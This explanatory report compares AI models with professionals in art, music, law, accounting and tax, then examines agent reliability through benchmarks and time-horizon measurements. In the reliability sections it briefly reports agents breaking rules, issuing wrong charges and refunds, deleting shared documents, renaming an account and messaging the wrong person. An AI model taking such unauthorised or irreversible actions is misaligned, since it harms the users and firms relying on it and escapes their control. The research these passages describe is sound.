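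Artists and their clients may also disagree about whether an imitation is good enough. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite research by Porquet and colleagues on software that copies an illustrator's style. Artists could consider its results failures even if those results were poised to replace their work. Trained and general readers disagree in a similar way, but this disagreement matters more to an illustrator's income because the client decides which picture to buy.

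A finished advertisement or film doesn't show how much of it AI made. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also cite a study by Erickson of firms that use AI in creative work, which found that AI had changed people's roles without replacing them and had made their contribution harder to see. If an artist picks the best of 200 clips, corrects the colours and redraws a hand, viewers will see only a good film "made with AI". It would be a mistake to credit the model alone when comparing that film with a designer's unaided work.

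Commissioned work isn't necessarily safe from AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked for excerpts that followed a detailed brief, and judges still preferred the fine-tuned model's. But the judges only had to choose between two finished excerpts, so the comparison didn't test how well the model handles revisions. A real client might like an excerpt but ask for a different narrator, and then ask for the original narrator with a shorter opening.

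### Music

Deezer, a French streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. Yet these tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). For several reasons, these figures can't measure the quality of AI music.

Fraud distorts the numbers of both uploads and streams. Streaming services usually divide much of their revenue according to how often each track is played. A fraudster can upload thousands of tracks and have automated accounts play them, spreading the plays so thinly that no single track looks suspicious. This requires a lot of music, but the fraudster has little reason to make it good. The law firm Venable (2026) reports that a musician in the United States pleaded guilty in 2026 to a scheme involving hundreds of thousands of AI songs.

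Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) puts the fraudulent share of streams across the whole catalogue at 8%. If 85% still held for AI tracks, real listening to them would be 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. That makes AI music look even less popular, but it also means that many of the uploads were not serious attempts to find an audience.

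Deezer also limits that audience. It leaves tracks it identifies as AI-generated out of its automatic recommendations and editors' playlists, and says this is why they get a small share of streams. It labels them too, which could put some listeners off, as AI labels do with readers of stories. Even without these measures, comparing AI's share of new uploads with its share of all listening would be misleading, because much of that listening goes to established artists and older songs. A fairer test would compare new AI tracks with new tracks by unknown musicians that had the same chance of being recommended.

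Other figures suggest that many listeners accept AI music without noticing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. However, one track in a large collection was enough to be counted, and the two figures come from different groups of people.

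In an earlier survey for Deezer, 9,000 people in eight countries heard two AI songs and one human song, and 97% couldn't tell which were which. Someone who flipped a coin for each song would get all three right 12.5% of the time, so the 3% success rate is worse than guessing. Either these songs misled people or the scoring was stricter than it sounds. With only three songs, a different choice could have given a very different result. Deezer also sells its detection software, so it benefits when people believe they can't recognise AI music themselves.

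A song that passes as human-made may still be dull, and the survey polled ordinary listeners, not musicians or producers. Its results are most relevant to stock music, such as a quiet track for a hotel lobby. Neither the survey nor the streaming figures measure whether AI can do what a film composer does, such as fitting music to a particular scene and rewriting it when the director cuts twelve seconds.

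## How does AI do in law, accounting and tax?

In law, accounting and tax, a piece of work can be almost entirely right and still fail because of one mistake. A wrong figure in a tax return can lead to a penalty, and a missed deadline can end a lawsuit whatever its merits. If a brief cites a case that doesn't exist, the judge may stop trusting the rest of it.

Errors in this work also spread. If a bookkeeper leaves a $10,000 repair bill out of June's accounts, the company's expenses and debts will each be $10,000 too low, its profit will be $10,000 too high, and its tax estimate will be wrong. An early mistake in a threshold, date or citation spreads in the same way, according to *Tax Agent Bench*, a test of tax research by the AI evaluation company Vals AI. The test's questions have an average of 23.6 checks each. Tax experts marked roughly 40% of the checks as ones that a correct answer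 must pass, so an AI can get most of the details right and still give very few correct answers.

### Twelve accountants against Claude Opus 5

The clearest case of AI beating licensed professionals in these fields comes from Mercor, a company that supplies data and expert work to AI developers. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that Mercor hired 12 accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. The report calls them junior, but all were licensed in the US as certified public accountants, with an average of about five and a half years of experience.

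The tasks came from the month-end close, when accountants make sure a company's records for the month are complete and correct. In each of four scenarios, the accountant had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. The accountants in the comparison worked without AI.

The accountants scored about 37% on average, with scores ranging from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. It cost $0.21 per grading criterion met, compared with $10.35 for the accountants if they were paid the median American accountant's wage, though a company would also have to pay someone to check Claude's tables. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the models' perfect scores left no room for improvement.

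AI took the lead recently, when OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025. GPT-5 later reached about 69%. Several recent models score at or near 100%, although some cheaper ones still score below the accountants.

The accountants scored only 37%, lower than their jobs would require, largely because of how Mercor made the tasks. The task writers had originally set out to defeat AI models, so they added realistic requirements that were hard to spot, and overlooking one number could make several results wrong. If a task had eight such requirements and an accountant had a 90% chance of meeting each, the chance of meeting all eight would be only 0.9⁸, or 43%.

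The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and had never worked for the companies in the scenarios. Someone who closed the same company's books last month would know which supplier bills late and which account always needs correcting. The task writers had predicted an average of 30% for junior accountants and 55% for mid-level ones, so the participants did slightly better than expected.

The study is strong evidence that AI is better than licensed accountants at finding and combining figures under these conditions. Twelve people is a small sample, but even the best of them did worse than Claude. The study is weaker evidence about senior accountants, who did not take part, and about accounting as a whole, since it used only four tasks. Barton points out that it did not measure communicating with clients, asking the right questions or building up knowledge of a company. In an ordinary month,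 an invoice may be missing from the files, and the accountant has to realise that it should exist and ask for it.

### Harder accounting tasks

AI does much worse on the benchmark from which Mercor took the simplified tasks. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies. The 42 experts who created the benchmark had a median of 11 years' experience, and they recorded every contradiction planted in the files. On average, a model has to find and read 7.5 files per task, and its answer has to meet 13.7 criteria. The requests don't explain methods that a competent accountant would know.

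In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, meeting 56.4% of the criteria on average. Each of the nine models attempted all 160 tasks eight times. Muse Spark 1.1 got the most tasks fully right at least once (21.5%), but no model got more than 2.6% of them, or about four tasks, fully right all eight times.

Larger budgets and specialized software did not help much. Raising the budget from $1 to $50 per task improved scores only for models that had been running out of money, and software built for accounting agents added an average of 1.2 percentage points. Mercor (2026) classified 19 of 24 failures by Claude Fable 5 as reasoning errors. Failures to find information or follow instructions were less common.

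The leaderboard ranks only models, so the 56.4% doesn't show that accountants are still ahead on the harder tasks. Experts wrote perfect answers, but they had designed the companies and knew where the traps were. Licensed accountants averaged 37% on simplified versions, and would probably score lower on the full ones if they worked alone and without context. The results do show that a company could not give these tasks to an AI and expect correct books, though the same is true of a newcomer who isn't allowed to ask questions.

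### Tax advice and the deadline nobody mentioned

In July 2025, *TaxCalcBench* reported that the leading models calculated fewer than a third of simplified American federal tax returns correctly. The models misused tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged people's eligibility for tax breaks. Those models are now well out of date.

A newer test by Surge AI, DAYJOB: Tax, also covers problems that the client doesn't raise. In one case, a client called Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and plans to sell it. She asks whether it would be better for her taxes to complete the sale in October 2026 or January 2027.

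Under the usual American rule, a seller pays no tax on up to $250,000 of the profit if she lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. The longer Anna waits to sell, the less of her time in the flat falls within those five years. The table assumes she had lived there continuously since before October 2021.

| Sale completed | Five-year period starts | Time she lived there within it | Meets the two-year rule |
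|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | October 2021 | Nearly three years | Yes |
| January 2027 | January 2022 | Over two and a half years | Yes |
| Late August 2027 | Late August 2022 | About two years | Only just |
| November 2027 | November 2022 | Under two years | No |

An AI agent correctly told Anna that she would meet the residence requirement on either date, but it didn't warn her that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027. Sales often fall through, and if a buyer withdrew in spring, she could have only a few months to find another. With a $200,000 profit and a 15% tax rate, missing the deadline would cost her $30,000. OpenAI's Astra left out the deadline in all five of its attempts, while Claude Opus included it in all five.

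The whole test has 50 cases and 1,789 files, with a median of 30 files per case. Tax experts wrote the cases and the grading criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. The top three models were Claude Sonnet 5.5, which passed 10.8% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 (9.6%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (9.2%). If each model attempted every case five times, as in Anna's case, they passed 27, 24 and 23 times out of 250, and these differences are too small to show much about which of the three is best.

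A deliverable that met 90% of the criteria would still fail, so a pass rate near 10% does not mean that nine out of ten answers were useless. The strict threshold is reasonable for tax, where the missing items might be a deadline and an undeclared source of income, but it doesn't distinguish a nearly finished return from a hopeless one. Surge AI had experts check that every case could be solved, but its leaderboard doesn't include results for tax advisers working under the same conditions. Mercor's results for accountants are a reason not to assume that advisers would score close to 100%.

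Surge AI and Mercor both have a commercial interest in their results. They sell data and services to AI developers, and a test that the best models fail can help them sell more training data. Ramp, Mercor's partner on APEX-Accounting, has its own accounting agent. These interests are a reason for caution about the low scores on the harder tests. They cast less doubt on the direction of the result in the accountant study, where the models got full marks, although that result also makes the companies that buy Mercor's data look good.

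### How accurate is AI at legal research?

Lawyers support their arguments by citing statutes and court decisions, called authorities, so that the judge and the other side can look them up. An AI can invent an authority, or cite a real one for something it doesn't say. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls invention only the simplest failure, because a real decision may also come from the wrong jurisdiction or be out of date. A search will quickly expose most invented cases, but someone has to read a real decision to find out that it doesn't support the argument.

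Legal publishers tried to solve this problem by having their AI tools search a database of real documents before answering. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Stanford researchers tested such tools and GPT-4 on over 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) puts the hallucination rate in the study's published version at 17% to 33%. Searching real documents had not made the tools safe to rely on, but the products have changed a lot since then.

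By July 2025, AI tools were outscoring lawyers in a blind comparison, Vals AI's *VLAIR*. Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith contributed 200 questions about American law, of kinds that come up in private practice. ChatGPT and three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) answered them, as did lawyers from an American firm who were experienced in legal research. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool that didn't use generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and suitability for a client 10%.

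The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The AI products also scored higher than the lawyers on each part of the score. Alexi reports that its own product scored 80% on accuracy alone and the lawyers scored 71%.

The lawyers' answers were shorter, and Vals AI thinks this lowered their scores, because a brief answer was more likely to leave out something on the law firms' list. Fewer of their answers scored zero, which matters to a client who will act on only one answer. They also did better than the AI products on four of the ten question types. Vals AI attributes this advantage to their handling of context, judgement and questions involving several states' laws, though only 14 questions covered more than one jurisdiction.

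Some of Vals AI's detailed results are inconsistent with its overall scores. It reports that the AI products did better than the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points on the questions where they did better. Those figures imply an overall AI lead of about 21 points, but the actual lead was between 5 and 9, so the overall scores are safer to use than the margins.

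The choice of products may have favoured AI. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) notes that important companies did not take part and that at least one took part but kept its results private, which a company with a poor score would have reason to do. At least one of the tested companies is also a customer of Vals AI. However, lawyers would normally ask follow-up questions to improve an AI's answer, and the study didn't allow any. The lawyers in the study represent competent researchers in general practice, so it doesn't show how AI compares with a patent lawyer on patents.

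Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* has newer scores for longer corporate-law assignments, such as drafting and reviewing contracts. GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9%, Claude Fable 5 67.4% and Claude Opus 5 66.5%. These results suggest that the best models are about equally good at such work, but they don't include lawyers' scores for comparison.

### Do newer models still invent cases?

ChatGPT models produce false legal citations, and the rate has not fallen steadily across generations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight generations of the models and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or the name belonged to a different case. They did not count real cases that failed to support the argument, so the true error rates are higher.

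Even a low error rate per citation can mean that many documents contain an error. The last column below shows the chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one false citation, assuming each is equally likely to be false and errors are independent.

| Model | False citations | Briefs with at least one, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 25% | Over 99 |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 22 |
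| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% | 74 |

In practice, false citations probably cluster in briefs on obscure points of law, so fewer briefs would be affected than the table suggests. But Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document and choose less famous ones than GPT-3.5 did. This may make a brief more persuasive, but it also creates more chances for error. GPT-5.1 is a year old, and the test used ordinary chatbot models, so the results don't apply directly to the best research tools of late 2026.

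Models also tend to pick an authority when none is suitable. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) used 5,314 passages from American court opinions, each missing the judge's description of what an earlier case decided. The model had to choose the missing description from five options or answer that none was right. For 1,670 passages, Demir had replaced the correct option with a description from a similar case, so "none" was the correct answer.

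The six language models chose a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those passages. The lowest rate was from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had scored 88.2% on the original version of the test, where one option was always right. A high score on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will say so when it finds no right answer. Most of the models were cheap ones on low reasoning settings, and none could search for the case, so stronger models might do better. No lawyers took the test for comparison.

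### False citations in court

Many of these errors reach judges. Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 19 October 2026, Demir found 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it didn't support. A British tracker kept by a barrister reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases the same month (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

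Many of the cases come from people representing themselves, but a growing number come from lawyers. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Tools made for lawyers do not entirely prevent the problem, as Charlotin lists CoCounsel and Lexis+ Protégé in two cases from April 2026.

Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a fairly typical punishment. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules with a brief that cited authorities invented by AI. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but did not fine the third, the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors.

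The consequences can be much worse, including for people who never used the AI. In New York, a federal judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who found them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's decision because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

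The counts can't be converted into error rates, because nobody knows how many filings people drafted with AI and checked properly. More use of AI would produce more cases even if the tools were improving, and judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for. Each case also involves a person who filed the document without checking it well enough.

Even so, lawyers rarely cited invented cases before they had AI, according to Liu and colleagues. Lawyers did make other citation errors, and the researchers' AI checker found several in briefs filed with state supreme courts before language models came into use. A fair comparison would therefore count misquotations and misread decisions on both sides, as well as invented cases.

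### Noticing what the client did not ask

AI's results in law, accounting and tax differ greatly depending on whether a test measures following instructions or spotting important problems the client didn't ask about. For example, an accountant who is asked to fill in a table can follow the instructions perfectly, but a good one will also mention it if the figures show that the company can't pay its staff in March.

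Barton attributes the models' success in the accountant study largely to the first skill. The tasks rewarded attention to detail, searching through files and following instructions closely. People get tired, skim later documents and forget conditions they read earlier. A model that reads every file equally closely has an advantage in a large part of an accountant's work.

DAYJOB: Tax has more cases in which the client's account is incomplete or wrong. The owner of a company that services industrial silos assumes it operates only in Alabama, but its crews' job log lists work in five states, each of which may have its own tax rules. An agent that accepts the owner's description could prepare a correct Alabama return and leave the company with unpaid taxes elsewhere. In another case, a separating couple asked how to divide their retirement savings. Claude Opus 5.5 told them they were not legally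 married and based its advice on that. Surge AI describes this as an assumption the model had not verified.

Clients who know little about the law are especially exposed to this kind of mistake. For example, a tenant may ask how to sue a landlord under a law that doesn't apply to the tenancy. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that the most likely and most worrying outcome is that the model accepts the mistaken premise and builds on it. The paper predicts this rather than measuring it, but the prediction fits the examples from tax.

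AI can notice such problems, though. Claude Opus found Anna's deadline every time. In the legal research comparison, one question accidentally named the wrong jurisdiction. The lawyers and three of the four AI products spotted the mistake and answered under the correct law. Vals AI left the question out of the scores because of the error.

The evidence on whether specialists are better at noticing issues a client hasn't asked about still comes mostly from professional experience rather than measurement. A tax adviser who handles home sales every week would probably mention the August 2027 deadline without having to look for it, while a general accountant might not. A fair test would give the same cases to the specialist, the generalist and the AI. It would also need to penalise irrelevant warnings, because an agent that listed forty possible problems would probably include Anna's deadline,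 but she might not read far enough to find it.

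## Why does an AI that can do a task sometimes fail at it?

The same AI model often gets a task right on one attempt and wrong on the next, though some results are consistent. Claude Opus always warned Anna about her tax deadline, for example, while OpenAI's Astra never did. Variation between attempts comes partly from chance in how models write. Vague instructions, small changes in wording and the number of steps in a long task also contribute. This matters when choosing between an AI and a specialist, because a client usually receives the result of one attempt.

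### Four parts of reliability

Engineers who build aircraft or nuclear power plants don't judge a system by its average performance alone. American aviation regulators, for instance, have a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, applied this way of thinking to AI agents. They divided reliability into four dimensions and illustrated each with imagined failures like these:

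| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts under the same conditions give the same result | An airline's agent approves a refund in three attempts and refuses it in two |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with rewording, new data formats and faulty tools | It books the right flight for "Friday morning" but the wrong one for "Friday AM" |
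| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail | It is 90% confident in warnings about bugs that prove right 55% of the time |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how much harm follows | It permanently deletes documents from a shared drive |

To measure consistency, the researchers run each task several times. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, the task's score is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks:

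C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks, pₜ is the success rate on task t, and Σ adds up the scores of all the tasks. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the measure is only useful alongside the success rate.

Robustness to rewording is an agent's success rate on reworded tasks divided by its success rate on the original tasks. An agent that succeeds on 80% of the original tasks and 60% of the reworded ones scores 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75.

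Predictability includes calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and results. The researchers ask the agent how confident it is after each task and group tasks with similar confidence. They then compare each group's average confidence with its success rate:

P = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|

In this formula, n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total number of tasks, y_b is the group's success rate and c_b is its average confidence. Suppose an agent is 90% confident about 60 tasks and gets 45 (75%) right. It is 60% confident about another 40 and gets 24 (60%) right. The gap between confidence and success rate is 0.15 for the first group and zero for the second. The first group makes up 60% of the tasks, so calibration is 1 − 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.91.

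Good calibration doesn't necessarily help a user find the mistakes. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers need checking. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure.

### Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time

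Two hypothetical agents process a firm's invoices. Agent A always fails on handwritten invoices, which make up a tenth of the total, and never fails on the others. Agent B has a 10% chance of failing on any invoice. Both are right 90% of the time, but they differ greatly on two common measures of repeated attempts: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

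| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@10 | 90% | Almost 100% |
| pass^10 | 90% | About 35% (0.9¹⁰) |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

The firm can give the handwritten invoices to a clerk and leave the rest to agent A. With agent B, it would have to check every invoice or accept that a tenth of them will be wrong. Agent B scores higher on pass@10, but that only helps a user who can make ten attempts and recognise a correct one.

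Researchers need to repeat each task many times to tell such agents apart. With five attempts per invoice, agent B would get 59% of the invoices right every time, and on those it would look as dependable as agent A. Its measured consistency would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64, so tests with few repeats make inconsistent agents look somewhat more consistent than they are.

### What improved over two years, and what barely did

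Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, with an agent that talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

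Each model attempted every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also used GPT-4o to write five rewordings of each task. In separate runs, they introduced faults with a probability of 20%, such as failed connections, or changed details such as date formats. A language model read the run records to find rule violations and rate their severity.

Across 24 months of new models, overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench, while on GAIA there were hardly any. The separate measures changed in quite different ways:

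- **Calibration** improved noticeably, especially in Claude models.
- **Rule-breaking** became much less common in the newest models. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most frequent violation.
- **Outcome consistency** stayed low. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but take them in a different order.
- **Robustness to rewording** varied a lot between models, with modest gains in the latest ones. Most models coped well with technical faults, so a failed connection often did less damage than a rephrased request.
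- **Discrimination** generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

The newer models' stated confidence therefore matches their overall success rate more closely, but it still isn't a reliable way to tell which answers are wrong. A reviewer who reads only the low-confidence answers will miss some mistakes.

The finding that reliability barely improved depends partly on how the researchers defined reliability. A third of their consistency score measures whether an agent takes similar steps each time, and another third measures whether it uses similar amounts of time and computing. Neither may matter to a client who receives a correct report. But outcome consistency, which clients do care about, was also low.

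The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It used two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and a single agent setup for each. Different software around the same models could give different results. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made the models look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

### Why repeated attempts differ

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines why agents that operate ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard perform inconsistently. It uses tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark on which some agents now do better than the human baseline. An agent running GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. It succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on about 42% of the tasks.

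That is a large share, but the agent could still do a sizeable group of tasks dependably, much like agent A with typed invoices. It succeeded in about 58% of single attempts. If every task had carried that same chance of success, the agent would have completed only 0.4% of them ten times in a row. It is difficult for a user to find out which tasks the agent can do dependably.

Removing the randomness can make a model more reliable, but it does not always do so. The researchers set the temperature to zero for three smaller models and eliminated the rounding differences that come from a busy server. Two became more reliable. The third, a version of Qwen, became less reliable, and the share of tasks it completed in all three attempts fell from 22% to 17%. An agent without randomness can still repeat the same mistake, and its surroundings can change from run to run. In another test, cosmetic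 changes to the screen lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's share from 61% to 56%.

Rewriting the tasks to spell out what counted as success helped more. In a separate test, a simulated user explained what was wrong after a failure, and the agent could retry up to five times. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed in all three runs.

| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Feedback and retries |
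|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 58% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 67% | 71% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36% | 38% | 63% |

Some of the original failures therefore came from reasonable readings of a vague request. However, the researchers took the clarifications from the benchmark's own grading program, and the simulated user also had access to the grading. Real clients seldom know their requirements so exactly, so they will probably gain less. Even with this help, GPT-5 failed at least one of three runs on more than a third of the tasks.

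### How small errors add up

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step has a 99% chance of success, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Success per step | Ten steps without an error | 100 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

If a model's success rate per step rose from 99% to 99.9%, its score on a test of single steps would barely change, but it would complete more than twice as many 100-step tasks. This is one reason agents can suddenly become useful for long tasks.

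The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the task. But people make plenty of mistakes in a long job and still finish it, because they notice and fix them. An agent can do the same, for example by running a program, reading the error message and correcting the code. If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but repairs nine out of ten of those errors, only 0.1% of its steps leave lasting damage, and its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%.

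Some actions can't be undone, though. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent's own work. The number of steps is a poor guide to risk, since an agent can correct a bad search but can't take back a message that someone has read. The paper also notes that repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty, so errors sometimes cause a long run as well as result from it.

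Errors can also make later errors more likely. A model works from the text so far, so a wrong figure in its notes feeds into the next step. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which earlier errors raised the error rate of later steps in models that answered without first writing out their reasoning. With reasoning switched on, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3, stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn. But a model that is simply told to reconsider can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Self-checking is more promising when the model has new evidence, such as a failed test or a total that doesn't match the bank statement.

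Research is hard for AI agents because an agent may not find out for hours that its idea was bad. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five well-received AI papers from 2025 and removed the new method from each paper's code, but left the data, the tests and the older methods. An agent then had to invent a method that beat the older ones.

An agent running GPT-5 tried each of five research problems three times. It beat the older methods in only one of the 15 runs, but in that run it also outperformed the solution that human researchers had published. On average, it completed 26.5% of the smaller tasks within each problem. In the failed runs, the agent often used its time poorly, put too much faith in weak ideas and had trouble coordinating several experiments. Progress levelled off after about nine hours, so a longer deadline would probably not have helped much. Agents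 running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between their best and usual results.

One success is too few to estimate how often an agent would beat the researchers, and newer models would probably do better. The comparison also favors the researchers, because a published paper presents the approach that worked, possibly after many failed attempts, which makes it more like pass@k than a single try. Still, a laboratory that paid for one run of this agent would most likely have got nothing useful.

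### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR measures how an AI agent's chance of success falls as tasks get harder. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has an agent attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons measure difficulty in human time, and agents usually finish the tasks several times faster.

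*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives GPT-4 a 50% horizon of four minutes, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person that long. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task lengths from the results of several benchmarks, puts the best models of late 2025 at about two hours for 50% success and 40 minutes for 80%.

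A simple model explains why the 80% horizon is so much shorter than the 50% horizon. Suppose the risk of failure is the same for every minute a human would need to do the task. An agent with a 50% horizon of H then succeeds on a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/H). Its 80% horizon is 0.32 × H, which is close to the one-third ratio in *BRIDGE*, and its 99% horizon is 0.0145 × H. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is nearly four hours and the 99% horizon is only about ten minutes.

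Real agents don't follow this rule exactly. For GPT-5, it predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but the actual figure is 25. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that repeated runs can show how the risk of failure changes during a task, but time-horizon curves can't. *Three hazards under one horizon*, a preprint it cites, adds that how this risk changes barely affects the trend at 50% but does affect every forecast of high reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at 99% to resemble those at other reliability levels.

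An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* breaks down GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some of its failures were like agent A's and others were like agent B's.

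Horizons have doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, two and a half months after Opus 4.5 had reached about five. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warns against taking the 12 hours literally, since the margin of error runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had only estimated how long humans take. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

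METR's November 2026 update includes much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

Agents do less well in ordinary work than these horizons suggest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's published figures on research tasks inside the company. Without human help, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated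 from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure.

Much of that difference may come from comparing figures that measure different things. Naam extrapolated the longer horizons from another index of model ability rather than taking them from METR's measurements. The hours also aren't equivalent, because METR times people who are new to the task, as a freelancer would be, while an OpenAI researcher already knows the company's code. A job that takes the researcher two hours might take a newcomer a day. METR also says its tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. A long horizon on such tasks is therefore good evidence of growing ability, but a poor basis for deciding how long to let an agent work unsupervised on a company's systems.

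### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Length and difficulty can't explain every failure. Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) has 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants that have different wording, objects or layout.

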